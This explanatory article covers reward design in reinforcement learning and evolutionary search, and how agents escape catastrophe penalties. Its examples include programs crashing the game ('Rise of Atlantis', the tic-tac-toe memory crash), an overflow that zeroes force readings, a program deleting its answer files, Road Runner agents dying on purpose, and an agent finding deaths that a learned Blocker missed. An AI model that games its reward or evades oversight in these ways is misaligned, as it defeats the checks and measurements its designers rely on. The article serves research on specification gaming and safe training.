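# How reinforcement learning agents end episodes to escape a catastrophe penalty

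## How ending an episode can avoid a penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that gives a higher total score. Designers who want the program to avoid a particular disaster often attach a large negative score to it. If the run can also end in a way the designer forgot to penalise, such as a software crash, the program may learn to end the run that way, avoiding the penalty without becoming any safer. Researchers and engineers have seen this behaviour in game-playing programs, in simulated robots and in a coding agent in commercial use.

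### Agents, rewards and episodes

The *agent* is the program that learns, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, such as the layout of a board or the speed and position of a car. The agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a *reward*, which is a single number that may be negative. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

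An *episode* is one run of an agent in its environment, from a start state until something ends it: one game, one drive, one attempt at walking across a room. A state that ends the episode is a *terminal state*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in the episode. Many designers also discount later rewards, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 50 steps late counts for about three fifths of its face value.

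Because outcomes depend partly on chance, training aims to maximize the *expected* return, the average return over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Many agents learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the return they will collect from a given state onward, which lets them pass up a reward now for a larger one later. Saying that an agent "prefers" one course of action to another means only that it has a higher expected return, so training tends to make it more likely.

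When an episode terminates, the rewards stop, which is arithmetically the same as the agent entering a state that it can never leave and that gives zero reward forever. (The algorithm treats a termination as final. After a truncation, such as a time limit, it still estimates the reward that would have followed.) In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward benefits every policy equally, so their ranking doesn't change. In a task that can end, the same change favours long episodes, which collect more of the extra 1s. A designer who assigns no reward to an ending has therefore still given it a value of zero, and whether that value is high or low depends on all the other rewards.

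### Why designers attach a large penalty

Ending the episode at a disaster without a penalty gives the agent a weak signal. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) illustrates this with the Atari game Breakout, where moving left and moving right may both give zero reward at a given moment, although one of them ends the game. The move that ends the game loses all future rewards, but the agent estimates those poorly early in training, so adding a negative reward helps by marking the bad move immediately.

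A *catastrophe penalty* is a large negative reward that the agent receives when it enters a state the designer has listed as a disaster. The designer's code usually ends the episode at the same moment. This is realistic, since a wrecked car can't keep driving, and it prevents the agent from offsetting the penalty with later rewards. An ending that the code detects and penalises in this way is a *listed failure*.

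The rule in *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of training under human oversight, was to make the catastrophe penalty much larger than the greatest total discounted reward an episode could yield, so that no amount of ordinary success could make up for a catastrophe. Some learning methods do not permit this. For the game Space Invaders, the same study used an algorithm that clips every reward to +1 or −1, so no single penalty could outweigh the rewards from a whole episode. Several proofs give bounds on how large the penalty needs to be, under assumptions about the environment.

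A *hard constraint* removes a forbidden action from the agent's choices, or overrides the agent when it tries to take it, whereas a penalty of any size leaves the action available and lowers the reward for taking it. *Trial without Error* points out that an agent trained on penalties alone cannot reach zero catastrophes, because it has to try catastrophic actions to learn that they are penalised. More importantly here, the agent can avoid the penalty in any way the reward calculation allows, not only by behaving safely.

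Designers have reasons for accepting this. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard methods need accurate models of the system and tend to make it conservative. The review classes reward penalties as soft methods, suited to exploration in simulation and to violations from which the system can recover. It recommends hard methods where even a single violation would be catastrophic, as with collisions in autonomous driving. Designers who use a catastrophe penalty are therefore applying a soft method where the review recommends a hard one.

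Constrained reinforcement learning is an intermediate approach. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments for safe exploration, illustrates it with a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires the designer to set the fine before training, whereas the constrained version lets the designer set an acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine during training until the agent meets it. The designer no longer has to guess the right fine, but the count still includes only what the code recognises as a collision, so a run that ends in some other way counts as collision-free.

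Large penalties are also known to make agents too cautious. *CSPO* (2026) observes that penalty methods often need large coefficients to enforce a constraint, and that these can produce overly conservative behaviour. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of game-like 3D tasks, provides experimental evidence. In one of its tasks, touching lava ends the episode immediately. The benchmark calls its stricter settings hard constraints, although nothing prevents the agent from touching the lava. Under these settings, two safety-oriented algorithms became so cautious that their rewards fell close to zero. One subtracts safety costs from the reward, and the other adjusts the weight on those costs during training. The exception was a task of descending into a cave, where the second algorithm learned to reach the bottom without falling. These agents held back within the episode, but the same pressure can lead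 an agent to end the episode if it has a way to do so.

### When leaving pays

An *unpenalised exit* is any way of ending the episode, or its scoring, that does not trigger the catastrophe penalty. The agent prefers such an exit whenever the exit's return exceeds the expected return of carrying on. Write R for the ordinary reward still to come, p for the probability of catastrophe, C for the size of the penalty and E for what the exit pays. Then the exit wins when

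E > R − pC, or equivalently when C > (R − E)/p.

Suppose an agent can either leave at the start, for a return of 0, or carry on and earn 1 per step for 50 steps, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe penalty C at the end. Carrying on has an expected return of 50 − 0.1C.

| Penalty C | Carry on | Leave at the start, free | Leave at the start, charged C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 | −100 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | −500 |
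| 1,000 | −50 | 0 | −1,000 |

At C = 100, continuing is worth 40 and leaving is worth 0, so the agent continues. At C = 1,000, continuing is worth −50 and leaving is still worth 0, so the agent leaves. The switch happens at C = 500. The exit is the same from the first row to the last, and every ordinary step still earns a reward of +1. The designer raised the penalty, presumably to make the agent safer, but this made leaving the agent's best option.

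The threshold of 500 assumes that the agent can leave only at the start. If it can leave at any time, it can collect 49 steps' reward and leave just before the dangerous moment, for a total of 49. This is better than carrying on, even at C = 100. With one step left, carrying on is worth 1 − 0.1C, so the threshold for leaving falls to C = 10. Discounting raises the threshold for leaving at the start, because the penalty comes later than most of the rewards and so shrinks more. At γ = 0.99, that threshold rises from 500 to about 646.

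The example also holds the risk at 10%, but a designer hopes the agent will reduce it. If careful behaviour brought the risk down to 1%, carrying on at C = 1,000 would be worth 40 and the agent would stay. Leaving only has to beat the best way of carrying on that the agent has learned so far, so it is most attractive early in training, when the agent is clumsy. At C = 1,000, the risk has to fall below 5% before carrying on beats leaving at the start, and an agent that has settled into leaving at once gets little of the practice that would lower the risk.

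If leaving also incurs the penalty C, the agent does better to carry on. At C = 1,000, leaving is worth −1,000 and carrying on is worth −50, and carrying on is better at every positive C because 50 − 0.1C always exceeds −C. The exit penalty can be smaller than the catastrophe penalty. With C at 1,000, an exit penalty above 50 keeps the agent from leaving at the start, and one above 99 keeps it from leaving just before the last step. A designer who knows that the exit exists can easily set this penalty.

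### Three reasons for leaving

Agents end episodes early for different reasons, which are hard to tell apart from behavior alone but need different fixes. Here, "reason" means the term in the return calculation that makes ending the episode score higher than continuing.

**Each step has a negative reward.** If each step in the example gives −1 instead of +1 and there is no catastrophe, carrying on is worth −50 and leaving is worth 0, so the agent leaves. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of lecture notes, gives a fuller example. A robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns with two exits, worth +1 and −1, and each move has a 20% chance of slipping sideways. At a reward of −0.04 per step, the robot takes the long way round to avoid the −1 exit. Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit despite the risk of slipping into the other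 one. Below −1.6284, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the −1 exit, because the penalty there is smaller than the total penalty for walking to the +1 exit. If the reward per step is positive, the robot never leaves.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general result of this kind for idealised agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. Such an agent may predict with a probability below 1 that it will receive another observation. Martin and colleagues interpreted the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying, and showed that it affects behaviour in the same way as a permanent death-state with a reward of zero, even though nobody programs that reward into the agent. They proved that if an agent knows its environment and all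 rewards are non-negative, it avoids certain death as long as some alternative has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment seeks certain death whenever an action leads there. Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues caution that practical agents may behave differently.

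Practical agents do show the effect, however. In imitation learning, where the agent infers rewards from demonstrations, the sign of the inferred reward can decide how long episodes last. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents with always-positive rewards ran every episode to the time limit and failed to learn the tasks. Agents with always-negative rewards did well when finishing the task was the only way to end the episode. When episodes could also end in other ways, as in a task of going to a particular door, these agents had shorter episodes and fewer successes. A designer who tested only on tasks that end on completion would mistake the shorter episodes for skill. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore uses two three-state tasks that are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased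 towards ending episodes early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

**A catastrophe is possible.** In the 50-step example, every ordinary step gives a positive reward, but the agent ends the episode because the risk ahead outweighs the reward from continuing. The theorems of Martin and colleagues do not settle this case because the rewards have mixed signs. Whether the agent ends the episode depends on the size of C and the probability of catastrophe.

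The closest published analogue comes from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, who compared three drives: one that arrives, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They asked at what probability of arriving, q, a reward function becomes indifferent between setting out and staying put:

G(parked) = q·G(arrive) + (1 − q)·G(crash).

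In the 50-step example, a penalty of 500 gives q = 0.9 and a penalty of 1,000 gives q = 0.95. Knox and colleagues were able to do this calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. None of the nine required a higher level of safety than the researchers roughly estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, although that standard hardly applies to one of them, which came from work presented as a racing game.

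On that evidence, published driving rewards usually penalized collisions far too little, and the natural correction is to raise the penalty. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that, with a heavy penalty, the algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is not safe enough for driving and get stuck not moving. They reply that a designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a light penalty and increase it to its true weight as the driving improves. They add that refusing to drive is sometimes right, as it is for people in severe weather. Crashing the simulator avoids the penalty in the same way as staying parked, but a parked car is actually safe, while an agent that crashes the simulator has learned nothing that would protect anyone on a road.

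Suppose a catastrophe has become unavoidable with five steps left in the example. Continuing is worth 5 − C, where C is the penalty, and ending the episode is worth 0, so the agent ends it whenever C is greater than 5. Almost any penalty a designer would think worth setting is that large.

An unpenalised exit also weakens the penalty's effect on earlier decisions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) analyses how a growing penalty changes the value of different actions. As the penalty rises, the value of actions that give up the possibility of staying within the safety limits falls without limit, while the value of actions that preserve it stays above a fixed floor. This widening gap keeps the agent away from danger. An unpenalised exit closes the gap, because a state from which the agent can no longer stay within the limits is always worth at least as much as the exit available from it.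 If exiting gives a reward of 0, that state is worth at least 0, however large the penalty C is. If an agent can earn 45 by behaving recklessly and then exiting, but only 40 by behaving carefully for the whole episode, training will favour recklessness. This is harder to notice than an exit at the start, because an agent that exits at the last moment may look competent for most of the episode even though the penalty doesn't influence its behaviour.

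A designer can often tell these cases apart by experiment. The first test is to set C to zero and retrain the agent. An agent that ends episodes to avoid a per-step penalty will keep doing so, while the others will stop. To distinguish a possible catastrophe from an unavoidable one, the designer can check whether any other action could still have prevented it at the moment of exit.

### Kinds of exit, and the name for the problem

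The exits that designers have left unpenalised include:

- **Crash:** the simulator or game software fails and the run stops.
- **Out-of-bounds state:** the agent reaches a position or a numerical value that the code treats as invalid, and the code cuts the episode short.
- **Reset:** the environment returns to its start state before the failure registers.
- **Deliberate death:** a game character dies in a way that costs less than the disaster ahead.
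- **Early stop:** the agent triggers a stopping mechanism that the designer meant for other occasions.
- **Discarded record:** the scoring code throws the run away, so the penalty never reaches the learning algorithm.

All of these can lead to *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples, including a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward function. An unpenalised exit usually involves both, because the environment permits an ending that the reward function does not mention. They trace specification gaming to assumptions that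 the designer never made explicit, typically about details the designer didn't think of. The assumption that a run will end only in the ways the designer has listed is of this kind.

Knox and colleagues object to the term because it unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective. They dispute the word more than the diagnosis, since Krakovna and colleagues also attribute the problem to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a weaker one would miss. For every exit in the list, then, the fact that earlier agents never used it is poor evidence that the next one will not.

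## Evolved programs that crashed the game or broke the score

Some early escapes of this kind, from 1997 to 2008, came from *evolutionary algorithms* rather than reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, each built from a list of settings called its genes. It tests the candidates, deletes the weaker ones and refills the population by mixing the survivors' genes and altering a few at random. It ranks candidates by a score called *fitness*, much as reinforcement learning ranks policies by their return. The algorithm judges each run as a whole, without learning value estimates or rewarding single steps.

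### Crashing "Rise of Atlantis"

In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) wanted evolved players to find bugs in "Rise of Atlantis", a turn-based strategy game under development at the TU Braunschweig. Players command heroes and troops, gather resources and take over settlements. Human testers tend to play a balanced game and avoid dull or obviously self-defeating moves, so they can miss flaws that only those moves reveal. Evolved players don't have these habits, and they can play thousands of games without graphics.

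Teams of six or seven undergraduates built three kinds of computer player over three months. In the simplest kind, the swarm, each unit chose its own actions. It had motivations such as hunger, loneliness and fear, and the genes set how strongly each motivation raised the probability of each action. The other two kinds made decisions for the whole side, and their programmers set much more of the behaviour by hand. Every computer player sent orders to the game server in the same form as a human player's orders and received only the information a human would see. It therefore could not alter the game's memory or shut the server down directly, and any crash had to come from orders that the game accepted.

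Nobody had a formula for how good a player was, so Salge and colleagues had the players compete against each other. The algorithm began with 128 players, paired them at random and deleted the loser of each match until 32 remained. It then bred the survivors to refill the population and repeated the cycle. The researchers stopped the algorithm after about 24 hours of computation.

Several players evolved ways to crash the game. Salge and colleagues explain this by the deletion rule: a player that lost was likely to be "killed", so being able to crash the game was an advantage. They describe the most elaborate crash in detail. In order of events, it works like this:

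1. The player leaves one of its heroes without food for a long time. The hero comes close to death, and its efficiency at every task falls.
2. The starved hero hires a troop in a settlement. The game calculates the number of recruits from the hero's efficiency, and the result can be zero.
3. The game creates the troop anyway, as a unit of zero people.
4. The game then registers a death in the troop and subtracts one from its headcount, which becomes −1.
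5. The game erases a unit when a death brings its headcount to zero. This headcount has gone from 0 to −1, so the unit stays.
6. The surviving "zombie" unit cannot die, and it crashes the game when the server tries to simulate a battle.

Human testers would have been unlikely to find this, because it starts with starving a valuable hero, which nobody does on purpose, and because it takes several steps that each look harmless.

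The zombie units also produced food and gold every turn. The game charges a troop one unit of food and one gold piece per person, so a troop of −1 people presumably gains one of each. A player with immortal units that produce income might win more matches even if no battle ever crashed. Salge and colleagues give no crash rate and do not compare players with and without zombie units. Their account establishes that the crash evolved and that the deletion rule favoured it, but not how much of the zombie units' success came from crashes and how much from the extra income.

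Another evolved player won under the rules as written by exploiting a flaw in the game's economy. It hired as many troops as it could, set them all to harvesting grain, sold the grain and hired more troops with the proceeds. Falling prices should have stopped this, but grain normally sold for two gold pieces and no price could drop below one, so the player's army grew exponentially. The strategy disappeared when the developers changed the minimum price. By contrast, the players that crashed the game didn't need a winning strategy, because they only had to prevent the match from producing a loser.

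### Deletion as a hidden penalty

"Rise of Atlantis" had no explicit negative score for losing, but deleting the losers acted as a penalty. Assuming a crashed match has no loser, the algorithm deletes neither player, and both enter the next round of breeding. If survival counts as 1 and deletion as 0, a win and a crash each score 1, and a loss scores 0.

If a player crashes a fraction c of its matches and wins a fraction w of the matches that finish, its chance of surviving a match is

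c + (1 − c)w.

A player that crashes gains c(1 − w) over an equally strong player that never does, so crashing helps weak players most. The table gives an invented example with a weak player, which wins 20% of finished matches, and a strong one, which wins 80%. It also shows what happens if the algorithm deletes both players after a crash.

| Player | Survives if a crash deletes nobody | Survives if a crash deletes both |
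|---|---|---|
| Weak, never crashes | 20% | 20% |
| Weak, crashes half its matches | 60% | 10% |
| Strong, never crashes | 80% | 80% |
| Strong, crashes half its matches | 90% | 40% |

Under the first rule, a bad player that crashes half its matches survives more often than an average player, which survives half the time. Each crash also saves the opponent, but the crasher benefits from every crash it causes, while any one opponent benefits only from those in its own matches.

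This can be fixed in either the game or the scoring. If the server refused to create an empty troop, or erased any unit with a headcount of zero or less, this particular crash would stop. But several players had found crashes, and each bug would need its own fix. A single change to the scoring, giving every match a result even if the match fails, can also cover crashes that nobody has found yet.

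Deleting both players after a crash selects against crashing, but sometimes deletes a good player because its opponent crashed the game. Replaying the match seems fairer, but crashing still gives a losing player some advantage. If the weak player crashes half of the matches it is about to lose, and the algorithm replays each of these until one finishes, the player survives a third of the time instead of a fifth. Awarding the match to whoever is ahead when the game crashes would remove the benefit for a losing player, but a player with a temporary lead could then crash the game to win.

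In "Rise of Atlantis" it would be hard to tell which player caused a crash and delete only that one, because the crash happened in the server, during a battle that could come many turns after the hero hired the empty troop. In a tournament where each entrant runs its own software, it is easy to find the program that crashed, and the obvious rule is that it loses.

### A crash charged to the opponent

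That rule produced a different loophole in a student competition at the University of Texas at Austin. The story appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class on artificial intelligence ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted programs that searched ahead through possible moves, but one entry was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm.

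The network received the state of the board and produced the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential function, so a few numbers could cover a very wide range of positions. A modest change inside such a network can shift the coordinates very far. For example, an exponential unit turns an input of 7 into about 1,100 and an input of 14 into about 1.2 million.

An evolved program won many matches by immediately moving to a very distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. If a program stores the board as a full square grid, a move a thousand squares away in each direction requires about a million cells, and a move a million squares away requires about a trillion, far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997.

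The crash in "Rise of Atlantis" left the match without a result, whereas here the match had a result but the rules counted the failure against the wrong side. A designer who closed the first loophole by making every crash count as a loss would have created the second, if a player could cause its opponent's program to fail.

The competition was meant to compare skill at getting five in a row, and these wins were no evidence of that skill. Arguably, the network still won fairly, because the board was infinite and the move was legal. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would not have crashed, and would have benefited from the network's wasted turn. On that view, the other students lost because they had written fragile programs.

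The organisers could keep the contest a test of play by limiting how far a move may lie from the existing pieces, or by using a referee program that stored the board and gave every entrant the same compact list of pieces. If a program still crashed, they would need to find the cause before awarding the match. Testing the evolved player against an opponent that could handle distant moves would also have shown whether it could win without the crash.

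### A force too large to record

Robert Feldt's experiments at Chalmers University of Technology explicitly penalized named disasters. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system for stopping aircraft on a runway. An incoming plane catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the brake pressure on the drums. At every 10 metres of cable, the control program reads how much cable has run out and how fast the drum is turning, then sets the pressure for the next 10 metres. Feldt evolved these control programs in a simulator, with populations of 1,000 over 200 generations.

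A good program had to stop the aircraft near a target distance and before 335 metres, where the tape reached its critical length. It also had to limit the force on the cable, the force on the aircraft's hook and the pilot's deceleration, which could not exceed 2.8 times gravity. The simulator added penalties for failing these criteria, and a perfect program scored zero. A companion experiment in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) added a penalty of 1,000 units for violating a requirement, plus a smaller graded penalty that guided the programs towards meeting it.

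Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, report that in 1997 Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but it almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were producing forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. The simulated landing would have destroyed the aircraft, but the simulator recorded almost no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot.

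Lehman and colleagues place the system on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's own papers place it on a runway. The anecdote also doesn't explain how the aircraft stopped. With no braking force, it would run off the end, and the published scoring would penalize the program heavily for that. The overflow must therefore have removed the force from the stress readings while still letting the simulated aircraft stop. Lehman and colleagues say only that the simulator "sometimes" estimated the force as zero.

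The programs braked disastrously hard during otherwise ordinary landings, but the excessive braking was recorded as zero. Every run finished normally and no failure was attributed to an opponent, so a penalty for crashes or unusual endings would have changed nothing. Raising the existing penalties would have made the problem worse, as it does with an unpenalised exit, because a program that braked somewhat too hard received the full penalty while one that braked extremely hard received none.

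The measurement needed repair. The simulator could stop and report an error when a number grew too large to store, or it could count any such number as a violation of every force limit. An independent check could also compare the recorded deceleration with the landing speed and stopping distance. An aircraft that lands at 70 metres per second and stops within 275 metres must decelerate at an average of about 8.9 metres per second squared, roughly 0.9 times gravity. A record that shows a complete stop with almost no deceleration must therefore be wrong, whatever caused the error.

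Feldt's published results suggest that the later experiments no longer contained the loophole. The best of his 80 evolved programs failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed on about 1,300. These scores are much worse than the near-perfect ones of 1997, but much more believable. He also warned that the evaluation environment had to be free of errors because every evolved program depended on it, which made it "a single point of failure."

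In a later study, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) tested 400 evolved controllers and found that none exceeded the limit on cable force. He suggested that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that a cheaper one might do. There is no sign that an overflow caused this result, and the same controllers had many failures on other criteria. Still, choosing a weaker cable based on this result would mean trusting that the simulator had calculated the largest forces correctly.

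### Selection without intention

None of these programs had to represent a crash, a forfeit or a false reading. In the swarm version of the "Rise of Atlantis" player, the genes contained weights for motivations such as hunger and fear. Random changes to weights like these will make some players neglect their heroes. If the neglect occasionally crashes a match that the player would have lost, the algorithm keeps the player for breeding without recording why it survived, and its offspring inherit many of the same weights.

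Small advantages build up quickly under this procedure. Reducing a population from 128 to 32 takes about two matches per surviving player. Suppose a rare type of player survives each match 60% of the time, while the others survive 50% of the time. If its offspring reliably inherit the behaviour, the type becomes about 1.44 times as common relative to the others each generation, and almost 13 times as common after seven generations. In practice, growth would be slower because mixing genes would sometimes break up the combination that caused the crash.

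Lehman and colleagues stress that evolution lacks foresight, and add that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than doing the intended task. The distant move, for example, won with one large number at the start of the game, whereas playing five in a row competently requires a network to respond to threats all over the board.

Another of their anecdotes involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. GenProg was scoring candidates by how closely their output matched the correct answers in a set of text files. A random change caused one candidate to delete those files when it ran. The scoring code treated a missing answer as a perfect match, so it gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others. Since the deletion gave the candidate no advantage over its rivals, it would make little sense to explain it as scheming against them.

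Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, needed three attempts to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system first tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria succeeded when he based elimination on copying rates in the main population instead of in a separate test. He tracked these rates along each line of descent and eliminated programs as soon as they outpaced their ancestors.

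The methods in these experiments are now decades old, but the problem persists. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 anecdotes from several branches of machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. They argue that such behaviour is common in modern systems and not limited to evolution. Related failures have appeared in physics engines that crash and in training pipelines that drop faulty records. The anecdotes are better evidence of how widely the problem occurs than of how often, because the stories in both collections were chosen for being surprising. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the runs in which evolution simply learned the task.

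## An Atari agent that died on purpose

In the Atari game Road Runner, reinforcement learning agents have learned to kill their own character because dying sends it back to a place where points are easy to collect. *Trial without Error*, the study of human oversight mentioned earlier, calls this behaviour the Score Exploit. The player controls a bird chased by a coyote, and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. On Level 1 the bird can easily outrun the coyote. The agent dies at a precise moment and has to repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

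*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists Road Runner among eight Atari games in which simple trial and error finds a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit that looks very different from human play. Its human player's best score was 20,200, a modest standard because the player had at most twelve attempts. The 2016 agents averaged between about 25,000 and 51,000, depending on the algorithm and settings. Neither paper describes the deaths, and the explanation of how dying benefits the agent comes from *Trial without Error*.

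### Why dying paid

In the 50-step example, leaving ended the episode, so the agent earned no further reward. In Road Runner, losing a life only moves the character to a restart point, and the agent can keep scoring. The agent may therefore score more by dying and continuing from the restart point than by staying alive.

In this example with invented numbers, an agent has three lives. It earns 2,000 points on its first pass through Level 1 and 1,000 each time it repeats the end of the level. It plays Level 2 badly and earns only 300 points per life there.

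| Plan | First pass | Repeats | Level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to Level 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 900 | 2,900 |
| Die once on Level 1, then go on | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Die twice on Level 1, then go on | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 4,300 |

Each time the agent dies on purpose, it gives up a life that would earn 300 points on Level 2 and repeats Level 1 for 1,000 points, a gain of 700. A third death on Level 1 would end the game without a repeat, so the agent scores more by using its last life on Level 2.

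The agent does not yet face a catastrophe penalty. It dies because it gains points from the reset, and it would stop if it could earn more than 1,000 points per life on Level 2. But an agent that dies twice on Level 1 reaches Level 2 with one life instead of three, so it gets less of the practice it needs. A human player would not get stuck this way, but the agent does because the exploit is what *Trial without Error* calls a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy would do better.

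Discounting makes the exploit more attractive. The Road Runner agent in *Trial without Error* used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its undiscounted value. The agent starts earning points from a repeat soon after it dies. Losing a life also shortens the game, but most of the points it loses that way would have come much later. An agent could therefore learn to die even when this lowers its final score.

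Some researchers set the learning algorithm to treat every lost life as the end of an episode. The algorithm then doesn't credit a death with the points that follow it, which should remove the reason for dying on purpose. This setting can also hurt performance, because losing a life is usually very different from starting a new game. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* found that it cut an agent's average score from about 1,127 to 143. The paper's Road Runner agents scored highly with and without the setting, but the two groups also differed in how much randomness the game added to the controls, and we can't tell from the scores how often the agents died.

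### Respawning as a shortcut in Bubble Bobble

Programs that don't use reinforcement learning can also exploit resets. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System. The program analyses a short recording of a person playing to find values in the console's memory that tend to rise, such as the score or the character's position. It then searches for button presses that raise those values further, testing many sequences in an emulator and restoring the saved game after each one.

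In Bubble Bobble, a dinosaur called Bub clears monsters from a series of single-screen caves. The program wasted Bub's first lives. Murphy explains that this was common in games where the character reappears soon after dying, because death "just looks like a fast way of warping to the corner". On Bub's last life, when he would not respawn, the program played carefully. This change supports Murphy's explanation and matches the table above, where the third death on Level 1 doesn't benefit the agent. The program otherwise played well and got further than Murphy's own recording.

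A program may choose a reset even when it doesn't improve the character's position. In Super Mario Bros., the program completed World 1-2 and immediately jumped into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy believes dying was the best option it had found. The reset set Mario back only one screen, the number of lives was not part of the objective, and the other button sequences being evaluated were probably making little progress.

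The program also used the pause button. On Bub's last life, it once paused for about a thousand frames, until its search found a sequence that killed three monsters. In Tetris, it paused just before the next piece would have ended the game and never resumed, so the loss never happened.

### Blocking deaths on Level 1

Researchers don't normally care how often an Atari agent dies. *Trial without Error* declared the loss of a life on Level 1 of Road Runner to be a catastrophe, and tested whether an agent could learn the game without causing one. The procedure had three stages:

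1. For 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action that was about to cause a death. The agent received a penalty for the blocked action and had to choose another.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to err on the side of blocking, since letting a fatal action through was worse than stopping a safe one.
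3. The Blocker took over, and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The same classifier controls both the block and the penalty, so if it misclassifies a fatal action as safe, the agent dies without receiving the penalty.

The first Blocker worked well until, after 16 million frames, the agent found a kind of death that the Blocker had not learned to recognise, and the exploit returned. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it.

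| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame | Average gap between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

Twenty minutes of work cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The aim was zero deaths, but the remaining rate would still produce about 1,000 deaths in ten million frames.

Reward records helped the researchers distinguish the exploit from ordinary failures. The death rate had jumped several times before the exploit returned, but reward fell during those jumps, so the agent was not gaining reward from those deaths. When deaths and reward rise together, a designer has much better reason to suspect that the agent is dying on purpose.

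The scheme prevented every catastrophe in two other games. In Pong, the researchers barred the agent from moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders they barred it from shooting its own defensive barriers. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of the three games. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A learned detector can therefore stop an agent that seeks out the catastrophe, at least when the catastrophe is as easy to recognise as a paddle in the wrong place, but deaths in Road Runner were more varied. A shorter version of *Trial without Error*, published at a 2018 conference, covers only Pong and Space Invaders, so the evidence on Road Runner comes from the 2017 version alone.

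### Would a larger penalty have been enough?

In the illustrative example, a deliberate death gains the agent 700 points. If every death on Level 1 costs a penalty C, the gain becomes 700 − C, and any penalty above 700 makes the exploit unprofitable. If the detector recognises only a fraction d of deaths, the expected gain is

700 − dC.

With d at 1%, the penalty has to exceed 70,000. With d at zero, no penalty is large enough.

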